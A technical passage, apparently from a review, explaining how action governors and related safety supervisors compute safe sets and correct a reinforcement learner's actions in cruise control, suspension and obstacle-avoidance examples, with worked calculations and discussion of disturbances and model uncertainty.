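Li, Chu and Kalabić used a compromise in their 2019 paper on active suspension, where a motor pushes between the car body and the wheel. A fixed controller chose the force, and the learner proposed corrections to it. Their version of $O_\infty$ contains the states from which the controller, without further correction, respects the limits with a chosen probability $\beta$. They did not require certainty because part of the road disturbance is random and has no upper bound.

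They enlarged the set by letting the supervisor plan $N$ corrections before leaving the system to the controller. To do this, they put the planned corrections into the state:

$$X = \big(x,\; u(0),\; u(1),\; \ldots,\; u(N-1)\big)$$

At each step, the first correction acts on the suspension, the others move up one place, and a zero fills the last place. After $N$ steps, only zeros remain and the fixed controller acts alone. The suspension state and the corrections together also follow a stable linear system, so the usual method for computing an output-admissible set still applies. The suspension has four state variables and one correction per step, so the new set has $4+N$ dimensions. The designer chooses $N$.

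To check a proposed correction, the supervisor fixes the measured state and the proposal, then looks for $N-1$ later corrections that put the whole list in the set. This search is a linear programme, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly, and it picks the plan with the smallest total correction. If no plan exists, the proposal is inadmissible. Because the supervisor solves this problem at every step, the engineers don't have to compute a large projection beforehand. They could eliminate the planned corrections in advance to get a set of states alone, but that could produce the very large number of inequalities described above.

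Planning enlarges the set, as the car at 6 m shows. With a target of 2 m, eight planned corrections are enough to include the car in the set, because they can raise the controller's command to full braking at every step. After eight steps, the car is at a gap of 2 m with the speeds matched, and the controller can hold it there.

When there are disturbances, the planned set can remain smaller than the full safe set however large $N$ is, because the same list of corrections has to work for every allowed disturbance. In practice, the supervisor will see which state it actually reached and plan again. The backward recursion takes this into account by letting each action depend on that state.

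### Letting the state leave and come back

An invariant set can have a complicated shape even when the limits are simple. Suppose a system's state rotates by 45° around the origin at each step while its distance from the origin shrinks by 10%, and the set is the square in which both coordinates lie between −1 and 1. From the corner (1, 1), the state moves outside the square to about (0, 1.27), then back inside to about (−0.81, 0.81). Two steps turn the square by 90° and shrink it to 81% of its width, so every state that starts in the square is back inside after two steps at the latest. If the real limit on each coordinate is 1.3, the state stays within it throughout. An invariant set for this system would need more sides than the square or a smaller area.

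The generalized action governor of Fang and colleagues makes use of such sets. Engineers choose a backup controller $\pi_0(x,v)$ and a set $\Pi$ of pairs of state and target with two properties:

- **Safety.** From any pair in $\Pi$, the backup controller with that target satisfies all constraints forever, whatever the disturbances.
- **Returnability.** From any pair in $\Pi$, the backup controller brings the system back into $\Pi$ at some later step, which may depend on the disturbances.

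Invariance is the special case in which the return always takes one step.

At each step, the governor looks for the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies the current constraints and, under every possible disturbance, leads to a state belonging to some pair in $\Pi$. If no such action exists, it applies the backup controller. While the state belongs to a pair in $\Pi$, the governor can choose the target that brings the backup action as close as possible to the proposed one. Once the state no longer belongs to any pair, the governor must keep the last target, because safety and return are guaranteed only if the target stays constant.

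The guarantee holds only if an allowed action exists at the start. That action leads to a state in a pair in $\Pi$, and from there the system either takes another allowed action or follows the backup controller, which keeps the system within the constraints until it returns. According to Fang and colleagues, returnable sets exist for some systems whose invariant sets are hard to design, and they can have simpler descriptions, which saves memory and computing time.

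For linear systems with convex constraints, they take $O_\infty$ itself as $\Pi$. It is invariant, so the backup controller never has to take over, and an action $u$ is allowed if

$$Cx + Du \in Y \quad\text{and}\quad Ax + Bu \in \operatorname{proj}_x(O_\infty) \sim EW$$

The first condition applies the limits to the current state and action. In the second, $\operatorname{proj}_x(O_\infty)$ is the set of states that have at least one admissible target, and $EW$ contains the shifts that disturbances can cause. The action $Kx + Lv$ always satisfies both conditions for some target, which gives recursive feasibility. But the learner can take any action that leads to a state with an admissible target, and this target may change from step to step. The learner can therefore train as the low-level controller, which a reference governor would not allow. The car at 6 m remains excluded because the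 fixed controller still determines the set. Fang and colleagues call the calculation simple and scalable but don't give timings.

### Sorting a finite list of states

If the system has finitely many states, targets and disturbances, no geometry is necessary. Fang and colleagues sort the pairs of state and target into accepted, rejected and undecided. The algorithm begins with a small set of accepted pairs that is known to be safe and invariant, for example the resting points that satisfy the constraints. It then examines the undecided pairs one at a time:

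1. If the backup action breaks a constraint, it rejects the pair.
2. If every disturbance leads to an accepted pair, it accepts the pair.
3. If some disturbance leads to a rejected pair, it rejects the pair.
4. Otherwise the pair stays undecided for now.

Suppose there are six pairs with the same target. Pair *a* is a resting point, and *b* leads to *a*. Pair *c* leads to *b* or *d*, depending on the disturbance, and *d* breaks a constraint. Pairs *e* and *f* lead to each other. The algorithm accepts *b*, rejects *d*, and then rejects *c*. It never classifies *e* and *f*, because they cause no violation but never reach an accepted pair, so the run ends only at the iteration limit.

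Unlike the backward recursion, this algorithm can safely be stopped early. Every accepted pair is sure to reach the initial set safely, so an unfinished run gives a smaller but still valid set. Engineers can also discard some of the accepted pairs to save storage, as long as they keep the initial ones. The remaining set may no longer be invariant, but it is still returnable.

A grid turns a continuous system into a finite one, but the number of pairs to check grows quickly with the number of state variables. In the paper's example, with two state variables, one target and one disturbance, the grid has 5,151 states and 101 target values, which makes about 520,000 state-target pairs. Each pair has 21 possible disturbances, so checking every pair once involves up to 11 million transitions. A system with four state variables on an equally fine grid would have about 2.7 billion pairs.

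Fang and colleagues found that the grid set closely matched the one from the linear method, apart from small differences caused by rounding. Strictly, the safety guarantee covers only the rounded system. The model moves each next state to the nearest grid point, which can be up to 0.25 away in each coordinate, and the example's disturbance doesn't include this error. To cover the original system, engineers would have to add the rounding error to the disturbance, which would shrink the set.

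### Joining convex pieces around obstacles

*Dynamically Feasible Planning and Control in Complex Environments* (Castroviejo-Fernandez and Kolmanovsky, 2026) handles obstacles by dividing the free space into convex polytopes that touch along their faces. Each polytope has its own output-admissible set. Moving from one polytope to the next is difficult because the first polytope's set must keep the system inside that polytope.

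They therefore add a convex bridge across each doorway. To build it, they remove the shared wall from each room's list of inequalities and keep the points that satisfy all the others. Suppose one room covers 0 to 4 m across and 0 to 3 m up, and its neighbour covers 4 to 8 m across and 1 to 5 m up. Without the wall at 4 m, the remaining inequalities describe a corridor from 0 to 8 m across and 1 to 3 m up, which lies within the two rooms combined and overlaps both. The bridge gets its own output-admissible set, and a reference governor moves the system from room to bridge to room through intermediate targets. The paper proves that the system never breaks a constraint and that the applied target reaches the desired one in finite time.

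A scene with many obstacles needs many output-admissible sets, but if all the rooms are boxes, the computer can build them from a few base sets. It computes one base set per output, for a limit of ±1 on that output, then scales, shifts and intersects these sets to fit each box. This works because scaling or shifting the constraints scales or shifts the set in the same way, and the set for two constraints together is the intersection of the sets for each. The system must be able to rest at the centre of each box.

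Castroviejo-Fernandez and Kolmanovsky timed this on a laptop for a lightly damped system with six state variables, using 100 random scenes for each number of obstacles. The averages were:

| Obstacles | Boxes of free space | Sets needed | Dividing the free space | Building the sets | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24 | 83 | 1 ms | 2 ms | 9 ms |
| 10 | 52 | 202 | 4 ms | 3 ms | 21 ms |
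| 30 | 207 | 850 | 450 ms | 20 ms | 558 ms |
| 50 | 397 | 1,657 | 5,584 ms | 55 ms | 5,882 ms |

The total time includes finding neighbouring boxes and building the bridges. On average, ten times as many obstacles required twenty times as many sets, which is only somewhat faster than linear growth, although the paper describes it as exponential. With 50 obstacles, almost all the time went into dividing up the free space, using a simple algorithm developed for the paper.

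Computing one set from scratch took 10.87 s. At that rate, 1,657 sets would take about five hours, compared with 55 ms for scaling. The 55 ms exclude the 3.26 s needed to compute the base sets, which is done only once for a given system. Even with that time included, scaling would build the sets for the first scene about 5,000 times faster.

The method was also fast at run time. In a simulated city with 35 buildings and 141 boxes of free space, a quadcopter flew to the same destination from 140 starting points without a collision. Choosing the target took 2.5 ms on average and 3 ms at most, which fits within the controller's 10 ms time step. However, the system may take a detour or be delayed, because it has to enter the admissible set of every room and bridge on its path, even when a faster safe route would skip some of those sets. Castroviejo-Fernandez and Kolmanovsky expect their sets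 to be much easier to compute than backward reachable sets, but they didn't compare the two.

The 2026 paper builds a reference governor, which would let a learner choose only targets. Its sets should also work in the generalized action governor. A state-target pair in any one of the sets stays there while the target is constant, so the union of the sets is both safe and returnable. The union need not be convex under the general theory of Fang and colleagues. The supervisor could find the closest allowed action for each nearby room or bridge separately, then apply the best of them. Neither paper includes this approach, and the 2026 sets assume a system without disturbances.

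## How does the supervisor change an unsafe action?

With the safe set computed in advance, the supervisor solves one small problem at each time step: it finds the allowed action closest to the one the learner proposed. Li and colleagues stated the problem in 2020 as

$$u(k) = \arg\min_{u \in U} \; \|u - u_\phi(k)\|_S^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad Ax(k) + Bu \in X_{\text{safe}}$$

Here $u_\phi(k)$ is the proposed action and $u(k)$ is the applied one. The supervisor minimises the weighted squared distance between them, $(u-u_\phi)^\top S\,(u-u_\phi)$, where the engineer chooses the weights in the matrix $S$. If the proposed action already leads to a safe state, the minimum distance is zero and the supervisor applies the action unchanged.

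Li and colleagues allow for disturbances by using the enlarged unrecoverable set from their 2021 recursion and keeping the predicted state, calculated without disturbances, outside that set. Their learner chooses from a finite list of accelerations, which makes the highest Q-value quicker to find, but the supervisor can replace an unsafe choice with any acceleration within the limits.

### The car at 6.5 m

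In the earlier example of a car at a gap of 6.5 m, closing at 4 m/s, the learner proposed to coast and the supervisor braked at about 1 m/s². The exact value comes from a hand calculation with the 2020 model, not from the paper. An acceleration of $u$ leads to the state

$$s' = 5.5 - 0.03125\,u, \qquad v' = -4 - 0.25\,u$$

This state is safe if full braking from then on keeps the gap at 2 m or more after every number of steps $j$:

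$$s' + \frac{j}{4}\,v' + \frac{j^2}{16} \ge 2$$

Substituting $s'$ and $v'$ turns each condition into an upper limit on the acceleration:

$$u \le \frac{112 - 32j + 2j^2}{1 + 2j}$$

| Steps of full braking after the next state ($j$) | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest allowed acceleration (m/s²) | 1.78 | 0.18 | −0.62 | −0.93 | −0.94 | −0.74 | −0.38 |

The strictest limit comes from the gap eight steps after the next state. Written out, that condition is

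$$1.5 - 0.53125\,u \ge 2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad u \le -0.94$$

An acceleration of zero is too high, so the supervisor applies the closest allowed value, −0.94 m/s². A quarter of a second later, the gap is 5.53 m and the closing speed is 3.76 m/s. Eight steps of full braking from there would leave a gap of exactly 2 m.

If the learner had proposed −1.5 m/s², the supervisor would have allowed it. If it had proposed full acceleration, the result would again have been −0.94. The weight $S$ doesn't affect the result here because, with one actuator, it is a single positive number that multiplies every squared distance by the same factor.

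### What the weights do when there are several actuators

The robot in the 2020 paper can accelerate in two directions, by up to 2 in each, and updates its action once a second. Its next position is its current position plus its velocity plus half its acceleration. As a made-up example, suppose a diamond-shaped obstacle covers the points with $|p_1| + |p_2| < 2$, and the robot is at $(-3.5,\,0)$, moving right at 2 m/s. The learner proposes zero acceleration, which would put the robot at $(-1.5,\,0)$, inside the diamond.

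One option is to pass the upper left face. The next position must then satisfy $-p_1 + p_2 \ge 2$, which reduces to $u_2 - u_1 \ge 1$. The robot can meet this condition by braking, steering upwards, or both. With equal weights, the smallest correction is to brake at 0.5 m/s² and accelerate upwards at 0.5 m/s². If $S$ weights changes along the direction of travel four times as heavily, the supervisor brakes at only 0.2 m/s² and accelerates upwards at 0.8 m/s². Both actions are safe, and the robot can still avoid the diamond after either one.

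Weights are also necessary when the actuators have different units. A change of 0.1 is slight for an acceleration in m/s² but large for a steering angle in radians, and an unweighted distance would count the two equally. Off-diagonal entries of $S$ raise or lower the penalty on particular combinations of changes. In the generalized action governor, Fang and colleagues also let the distance measure depend on the state, so an engineer could penalize steering corrections more heavily at high speed. These choices don't change which actions are allowed.

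### Why going around an obstacle needs yes/no variables

The robot could equally well pass the lower left face by braking at 0.5 and accelerating downwards at 0.5. The upward and downward actions are both safe, but their average is unsafe because braking at 0.5 without steering takes the robot to $(-1.75,\,0)$, which is still inside the diamond.

This rules out the usual method. A problem with a quadratic objective and a list of linear inequalities is a *quadratic programme*, which computers solve quickly. But all the inequalities in the list have to hold together, so the allowed actions form a convex set, and the average of two allowed actions is always allowed. That suits the car, which has to satisfy every limit in the table. A point outside the diamond has to satisfy only one of these four:

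$$p_1+p_2 \ge 2, \quad p_1-p_2 \ge 2, \quad -p_1+p_2 \ge 2, \quad -p_1-p_2 \ge 2$$

To express "at least one", Li and colleagues give each face a variable $\delta_i$ that is either 0 or 1, and use a large number $M$ to switch inequalities off. For the diamond this gives

$$\begin{aligned}
p_1'+p_2' &\ge 2 - M(1-\delta_1)\\
p_1'-p_2' &\ge 2 - M(1-\delta_2)\\
-p_1'+p_2' &\ge 2 - M(1-\delta_3)\\
-p_1'-p_2' &\ge 2 - M(1-\delta_4)\\
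\delta_1+\delta_2+\delta_3+\delta_4 &= 1
\end{aligned}$$

where $p'$ is the next position, a linear function of the action. If $\delta_3 = 1$, the third line is the real condition for passing the upper left face. If $\delta_3 = 0$ and $M = 10$, the line only demands that $-p_1' + p_2'$ be at least −8, which is true wherever the robot can get to in one step. The last line makes the solver pick one face. A robot that is beyond two faces at once loses nothing by this, because either of them will do.

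$M$ has to be large enough to switch an inequality off completely, but an enormous value is risky because solvers accept a $\delta$ very close to 1 as 1. With $M$ at a million and a tolerance of one millionth, a condition that should hold could be violated by a metre.

The full supervisor has to keep the next state out of every piece of the unrecoverable set, not just out of the obstacle. If piece $j$ consists of the states with $G_{i,j}x < g_{i,j}$ for all of its faces $i$, the constraints are

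$$G_{i,j}\big(Ax(k)+Bu\big) \ge g_{i,j} - M(1-\delta_{i,j}), \qquad \sum_i \delta_{i,j} = 1 \ \text{ for every } j$$

The solver chooses the action and all the $\delta$'s together. The objective is quadratic, the constraints are linear and some variables must be whole numbers, so the problem is a *mixed-integer quadratic programme*.

Once the $\delta$'s are fixed, an ordinary quadratic programme remains, but the problem is difficult because there are so many ways to fix them. The robot's exclusion zone has eight faces, four for the diamond and four for the speed limits. Twenty pieces with eight faces each would need 160 yes/no variables, with about $10^{18}$ ways to choose one face per piece.

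Solvers use *branch and bound* to avoid trying them all. They first let the $\delta$'s take fractional values, which gives a lower limit on the cost, then fix variables one at a time and drop every branch that can't beat the best solution so far. In the diamond example, the fractional problem doesn't help because the learner's original action satisfies all the constraints with every $\delta$ at 0.25 and $M = 10$, which makes the lower limit zero. The solver then has to check the faces. The two on the far side are out of reach, and the two on the near side tie at a squared distance of 0.5, so it can return either.

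Li and colleagues (2022) reduce the number of variables by listing the polytopes that make up the safe set instead of the unsafe pieces. Each safe polytope needs only one yes/no variable, however many faces it has. However, all the next states that the uncertainty allows must fit into a single polytope, even when two neighbouring ones together would contain them. The paper's backward recursion imposes the same restriction, which makes the safe set smaller.

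### Settling the yes/no choices beforehand

In *Certified Inductive Synthesis for Online Mixed-Integer Optimization*, Zamponi, Incerto and colleagues (2025) choose the yes/no values before run time. Their example is a controller that plans several steps ahead around an obstacle, with one yes/no variable for each face of the obstacle at each time step. Other researchers had trained neural networks to guess these values, but a wrong guess can leave the remaining problem without a solution. Zamponi and colleagues instead build a map that assigns one set of yes/no values to each region of starting states. A verifier then searches for a starting state where the assigned values don't work. If it finds one, the algorithm splits that region and repeats the process until the verifier finds no more. At run time, the controller looks up the values and solves only the continuous part.

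They did not apply this to an action governor, but it would suit one well. Whether a set of yes/no values works depends only on the current state, not on what the learner proposes, so the map would not need the proposal as an input. The resulting action would be safe, but not always the safe action closest to the proposal. Suppose the map sends the robot in the diamond example past the upper left face, and the learner proposes to brake at 0.5 and steer down at 0.5. That proposal is safe, yet the supervisor would replace it with braking at 1 m/s² and no steering. To prevent this, the supervisor would have to first check whether the proposal is already safe.

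### Searching between the proposal and a known safe action

Li and colleagues also offer a method that takes less computation and needs no solver. It requires a *safe-mode policy*, a rule that assigns each state in the safe set an action that keeps the next state in the set. The engineer can make this rule as cautious as they like. For a car, it could be automatic emergency braking.

The supervisor considers only mixtures of the proposed action and the safe-mode action $u_\psi$:

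$$u = \lambda\, u_\phi + (1-\lambda)\, u_\psi, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

The supervisor first tests the proposed action ($\lambda = 1$) and applies it if it is safe. Otherwise it tests the midpoint between the proposal and the safe-mode action. If the midpoint is safe, it searches the half nearer the proposal, and if not, the half nearer the safe-mode action. It repeats this until the remaining interval is short enough, then applies the end that passed the test. Each test only checks whether one predicted state lies in the safe set.

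For the car at 6.5 m, with full braking as the safe-mode action, the search goes as follows:

| Acceleration tested (m/s²) | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.75 | −0.875 | −0.9375 | −0.96875 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next state safe? | no | yes | no | no | no | no | yes |

After seven tests the supervisor would brake at 0.97 m/s², compared with the exact answer of 0.94 m/s². More tests would bring the braking closer to the exact answer without making it too weak to be safe.

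With two actuators, the search can miss the closest safe action because that action may not be on the line it searches. If the robot's safe-mode action is to brake straight back at 2 m/s², the search ends at braking of 1 m/s² with no steering. The squared distance from the proposal is then 1, twice the minimum. An obstacle can also split the safe part of the line into several stretches. When a midpoint is unsafe, the search discards everything between it and the proposal, including any safe stretch there. The applied action is still safe, because the supervisor has either tested it or taken it from the safe-mode policy.

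Li and colleagues tried this on the robot in simulation. The robot started at $(-10,\,0)$, and a diamond-shaped obstacle blocked the straight path to its target at $(10,\,0)$. The underlying controller respected the limits on speed and acceleration but ignored the obstacle. For the safe mode, they surrounded the diamond with a field of equal-length arrows that push the robot away, and took the acceleration from the arrow at the robot's current position. The robot went around the diamond and reached the target without a collision. Path planners often use such repulsive fields, but they fix in advance the balance between reaching the target and avoiding the obstacle, whereas the bisection adjusts it at every step.

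The guarantee depends on the safe-mode policy working from every state in the safe set, and Li and colleagues do not prove that the arrows meet this condition. The condition is hard to meet when the safe set is the largest possible one, because at its edge only one action may work. Full braking meets it for the car. There is no obvious reason why a field that depends on the robot's position but not its velocity would meet it everywhere.

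### Drawing a safe action at random

The closest allowed action can be a poor choice for a learner that is trying to explore. At a gap of 6.5 m, the supervisor replaces every proposal between −0.94 and 2 m/s² with −0.94 m/s². The learner may propose dozens of different accelerations in this state and see the outcome of only one.

Li, Chu and Kalabić therefore chose a random admissible action in their 2019 suspension work. If no admissible plan of $N$ corrections starts with the proposed one, their supervisor draws a different plan by *hit-and-run sampling*:

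1. Start from any admissible plan for the current state, which is a point in an $N$-dimensional polytope.
2. Choose a random direction and find how far the plan can move that way before it leaves the polytope.
3. Move a random fraction of that distance.
4. Repeat a fixed number of times, then apply the first correction of the final plan.

Every point visited is admissible, because the polytope is convex and each move stays between two of its points. The method doesn't have to list the polytope's corners or discard inadmissible samples. For the car, an ideal random draw could produce any acceleration from −2 to −0.94 m/s², so the learner would see the results of both gentle and hard braking.

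The 2019 paper states that the samples become uniform over the polytope as the number of moves grows. That is true of standard hit-and-run, which picks a point from the whole line through the current one. The formula printed in the paper moves towards only one end of that line, which favours the edges. In one dimension, the outermost tenth at each end would together receive about 41% of the samples instead of 20%. Even if plans were sampled uniformly, first corrections with more admissible continuations would come up more often, though neither effect makes an action unsafe.

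Random sampling can change the action more than necessary. The car might brake at 1.9 m/s² when 0.94 would have been enough, and passengers would notice the difference. Random sampling also makes little sense once learning is over. The paper at one point calls the sampled action the closest safe control, but the algorithm has no step that minimises the distance, and the experiments don't compare the two kinds of correction.

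### When no allowed action exists

With the returnable sets of Fang and colleagues, the correction problem may have no solution, in which case the backup controller takes over. Suppose the rotating system from before has the same returnable square between −1 and 1 and the same real limit of 1.3, but the learner can now add up to 0.2 in either direction to each coordinate, while the backup controller adds nothing.

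From the corner $(1, 1)$, the next state is $(0,\,1.27)$ plus the action. Getting back into the square would take an action of −0.27 on the second coordinate, but only −0.2 is available. The correction problem therefore has no solution, and the supervisor applies the backup action, zero, whatever the learner proposed. The state leaves the square but stays within 1.3.

At the next step, the supervisor tries to solve the correction problem again. The next state would be $(-0.81,\,0.81)$ plus the action, so a proposal such as $(0.1,\,0.1)$ leads back into the square, and the supervisor does not change the proposal. The learner regains control after one step of backup control, while the state is still outside the set. In less favourable cases, the backup controller may have to act for longer.

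### Training a neural network to imitate the supervisor

Li and colleagues point out in the 2022 paper that safety-critical software may need certification, which is difficult for a program that contains an optimisation solver, even a fast one. Their alternative is *imitation learning*, in which a network learns to copy an expert's behaviour from examples. The expert here is the trained policy together with its supervisor. They record many states, each with the action that the supervisor finally applied, then train the network to produce that action from the state. At run time the network replaces both the policy and the supervisor, which cut computing time by over 95% in their simulations.

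The guarantee is lost, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, because nothing checks the network's output. Training reduces the average error over the recorded states, but safety depends on the error in each state, and near the edge of the safe set even a small error can be unsafe. For example, when the gap is exactly 6 m and the car is closing at 4 m/s, only full braking is safe. If the network brakes at 1.95 m/s² instead of 2, and then brakes fully from the next step on, the gap still falls to 1.98 m. Li and colleagues argue that many applications can tolerate a slight violation like this.

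Obstacles can cause larger errors. The supervisor steers up when the robot is slightly above the diamond's axis and down when it is slightly below. The correct action therefore changes abruptly at the axis, but the output of an ordinary neural network changes continuously with the state. Somewhere near the axis, the network is likely to produce a mixture of the two actions, such as mild braking with no steering, which takes the robot into the diamond. The network was tested on a soft-landing problem with no obstacle to pass on one side or the other, so the test doesn't show how serious this is.

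## When does the promise of no violations hold?

The action governor's guarantee is proved for a model, so it applies to a real car only if the car behaves as the proof assumes. The 2020 proof assumes that the model predicts the next state exactly. No model of traffic does that, so Li and colleagues allowed for disturbances in 2021 and for uncertain parameters in 2022. These allowances make the safe set smaller. The guarantee still depends on other assumptions, such as that the car starts in a safe state and that the solver is fast enough.

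### Planning for the worst disturbance

In the 2021 version, Li and colleagues add a disturbance $w$ to the model:

$$x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) + Ew(k), \qquad w(k) \in W$$

The polytope $W$ contains every disturbance the engineers want to allow for, and the matrix $E$ describes how a disturbance changes the state. The unrecoverable sets become

$$X_k = X_0 \cup \{x : \text{for every } u \in U \text{ there is a } w \in W \text{ with } Ax + Bu + Ew \in X_{k-1}\}$$

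The order of "for every action" and "there is a disturbance" matters because the supervisor has to choose an action before the disturbance is known. In a made-up system with $x' = x + u + w$, suppose $u$ and $w$ both lie between −1 and 1 and $x$ has to stay between −0.5 and 0.5. If the supervisor could measure $w$ first, it could cancel $w$ with $u = -w$ and keep the state at 0 forever. Because it has to act first, some disturbance can push the state at least 1 away from 0, whatever the action was. Every state is therefore unrecoverable, though limits of −1 and 1 would be just wide enough for the supervisor to keep $x$ within them.

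In terms of sets, the condition on $x$ is

$$Ax \in \big(X_{k-1} \oplus (-EW)\big) \sim BU$$

The computer first enlarges $X_{k-1}$ by all the points from which some disturbance leads into it. It then shrinks the result to the points from which no action leads out of it. In the example, the forbidden states are those beyond ±0.5. Enlarging them by 1 covers the whole line, and shrinking then changes nothing. In the opposite order, shrinking would leave the states beyond ±1.5, enlarging would bring back those beyond ±0.5, and the state 0 would wrongly count as safe.

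*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) has the same order in a formula that uses numbers instead of sets:

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_{a}\, \min_{d}\, V\big(f(s,a,d)\big)\Big\}$$

Here $f(s,a,d)$ is the next state after action $a$ and disturbance $d$, and $\ell(s)$ is the safety margin in state $s$. The margin is negative in the failure set. The maximum over actions is outside the minimum over disturbances, so the action is chosen first and the disturbance can depend on it. The safe states are those where $V$ is not negative.

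As with the earlier recursion, each action can depend on the state the system has reached. A state is therefore outside $X_k$ exactly when some rule that picks each action based on the current state avoids the exclusion zone for $k$ steps under every allowed sequence of disturbances. The 2021 paper leaves the proofs to a later publication, but the compactness argument for the disturbance-free case carries over. That argument requires the sets to stay open, and enlarging an open set leaves it open.

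### What the allowance costs

In the 2021 cruise control model, the following car can brake at 3 m/s² and the lead car at 1.5 m/s². Suppose the follower is closing at 6 m/s. If the lead car holds its speed, the follower needs two seconds of full braking to match it, and at least 6 m of gap to avoid a collision. If the lead car brakes at 1.5 m/s² throughout, the closing speed falls by only 1.5 m/s every second, so the follower needs four seconds and at least 12 m.

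In general, the gap needed is $c^2 / 2(b - w)$, where $c$ is the closing speed, $b$ the follower's braking limit and $w$ the lead car's. For a closing speed of 6 m/s this gives:

| Hardest braking assumed for the lead car (m/s²) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap needed | 6 m | 7.2 m | 9 m | 12 m | 18 m | 36 m | no gap is enough |

With the bound of 1.5 m/s², the learner can never try anything at gaps between 6 and 12 m at this closing speed, even if the lead car never brakes.

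Some of this caution is unnecessary because the model allows for situations that cannot happen. It puts no lower limit on the lead car's speed, so its worst case includes a lead car that brakes to a stop and then reverses. Suppose the follower drives at 9 m/s and the lead car at 3 m/s. A real lead car braking at 1.5 m/s² would stop in two seconds, after travelling 3 m. The follower needs 13.5 m to stop, so a gap of 10.5 m is enough. The model requires 12 m because in its worst case the two cars reach the same speed only when both are rolling backwards at 3 m/s.

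The model also lets the lead car switch from full acceleration to full braking between one step and the next. *Less Conservative Robust Reference Governors and Their Applications* (2024) points out that a reference governor can be over-cautious if it accounts for how large a disturbance can be but not how fast it can change. The car's supervisor is over-cautious for the same reason. If the lead car starts at constant speed and can change its acceleration by at most 1 m/s² per second (a made-up limit), it needs 1.5 seconds to reach its hardest braking. The gap needed at a closing speed of 6 m/s then drops from 12 m to about 8.5 m. To use this smaller gap, the supervisor would need the lead car's current acceleration as a fourth state variable, which would make the sets harder to compute.

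### A lead car that brakes harder than assumed

Li and colleagues took the bound of 1.5 m/s² from FTP75, a standard driving cycle that represents typical city driving. A driver in an emergency on a dry road can brake about five times as hard, and the guarantee does not cover braking that hard.

If the follower has no spare distance, it can crash even when the lead car exceeds the permitted braking only briefly. Suppose the follower is closing at 6 m/s with a gap of exactly 12 m. The lead car brakes at 2.5 m/s² for one second and then at the permitted 1.5 m/s², while the follower brakes fully throughout. After the first second, the gap is 6.25 m and the closing speed is 5.5 m/s. The follower would need about 10 m from there, so it hits the lead car at about 3.4 m/s. With an initial gap of 16 m, it would just have avoided the collision, though the proof would not have guaranteed this.

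Assuming that the lead car brakes harder would not work here. The required gap grows quickly, as the table shows, and if the lead car brakes at 3 m/s², a follower that is closing at all has no safe state. But Li and colleagues set the follower's own limit of 3 m/s² for comfort, and its brakes can do better. A supervisor that may use the full brakes in an emergency could allow for a lead car that brakes much harder, with the same gap.

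*LEAP-CBF* (2026) gives its safety filter a budget for the disturbance over time instead of a limit at each moment, so the filter can allow for a short, violent push. In the paper's simulations, the disturbances exceeded the momentary limits that the usual filters assumed but stayed within the budget. Collisions happened with the usual filters but not with the budget filter. Because the disturbances met one method's assumptions and broke the other's, the result illustrates how the methods differ but isn't a fair comparison of their performance. If the budget is a plain running total, a weak disturbance that never stops will eventually exceed it, while a momentary limit can cover such a disturbance indefinitely.

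### Unknown parameters and switching models

Some errors in a model are not extra inputs. In the 2022 paper, Li and colleagues control a carriage on a spring that delivers tools between work stations. Its mass can be anything from 0.5 to 1.5 kg, depending on the load. An electromagnet pulls it with a force $F$ of up to 10 N, and a disturbance adds up to 1 N in either direction. After a step of 0.1 s the velocity is

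$$v' = v + \frac{0.1}{m}\,\big(F - 0.8\,v - F_s + w\big)$$

where $F_s$ is the spring force. Engineers could treat the unknown mass as one more disturbance on the velocity, but the size of that disturbance would have to cover the worst case. With a net force of 10 N, the velocity changes by 0.67 m/s for the heaviest carriage and by 2 m/s for the lightest, so the allowance would be about ±0.67 m/s per step. It would apply even when the forces balance and the mass makes no difference. Keeping the mass in the model as an uncertain parameter avoids this waste.

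To cover every possible mass, the supervisor only has to check the two extremes, 0.5 kg and 1.5 kg, which are the *vertices* of the uncertainty. The velocity depends linearly on $1/m$, so the next states for all the masses in between lie on the straight line between the next states for these two. If both ends of that line are in a convex set, so is the whole line.

Suppose the carriage is 1 m from the spring's neutral point, moving at 2 m/s, and the proposed force is 5 N. The spring pulls back with 1 N and the damping with 1.6 N, which leaves 2.4 N before the disturbance. The four extreme cases give these velocities:

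| | Disturbance −1 N | Disturbance +1 N |
|---|---|---|
| Mass 0.5 kg | 2.28 m/s | 2.68 m/s |
| Mass 1.5 kg | 2.09 m/s | 2.23 m/s |

The carriage will be at 1.2 m in every case. The force is allowed if a convex safe set contains the states at that position with velocities of 2.09 and 2.68 m/s. The number of cases doubles with each additional parameter that varies independently, so ten such parameters in total would give 1,024 cases.

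The vertex check fails for a safe set that is not convex. Suppose the safe velocities at some position are 0 to 2 m/s and 3 to 5 m/s, and an action leads to 1.9 m/s for the heaviest carriage and 3.1 m/s for the lightest. Both velocities are safe, but a carriage of medium weight can end up at an unsafe velocity between 2 and 3 m/s. The 2022 supervisor therefore requires all possible next states to fit into a single polytope of the safe set. This rule makes the safe set smaller, by an amount that can depend on how the software divides the set. If the safe velocities were 0 to 5 m/s but the software stored them as 0 to 2 and 2 to 5, the rule would reject the same action even though all the possible next velocities are safe.

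The 2022 model is also *piecewise affine*, meaning it switches between linear rules, each with a constant term, depending on which region the state is in. The carriage's spring has a stiffness of 1 N/m up to 1.75 m from its neutral point and 0.8 N/m beyond that. The recursion handles each region, or *mode*, separately and joins the results.

Switching creates a new way for recursive feasibility to fail. As in Bertsekas's example, the right first action may depend on the number of steps $k$, so that no single action works for every $k$. Li and colleagues rule this out with the condition

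$$\operatorname{Proj}_x\Big[\bigcap_{k=0}^{\infty} \Lambda_k\Big] = \bigcap_{k=0}^{\infty} \operatorname{Proj}_x\big[\Lambda_k\big]$$

where $\Lambda_k$ contains the pairs of a state and an action that leads into the $k$-step safe set (the states from which the system can stay safe for $k$ steps), and $\operatorname{Proj}_x$ drops the action from each pair.

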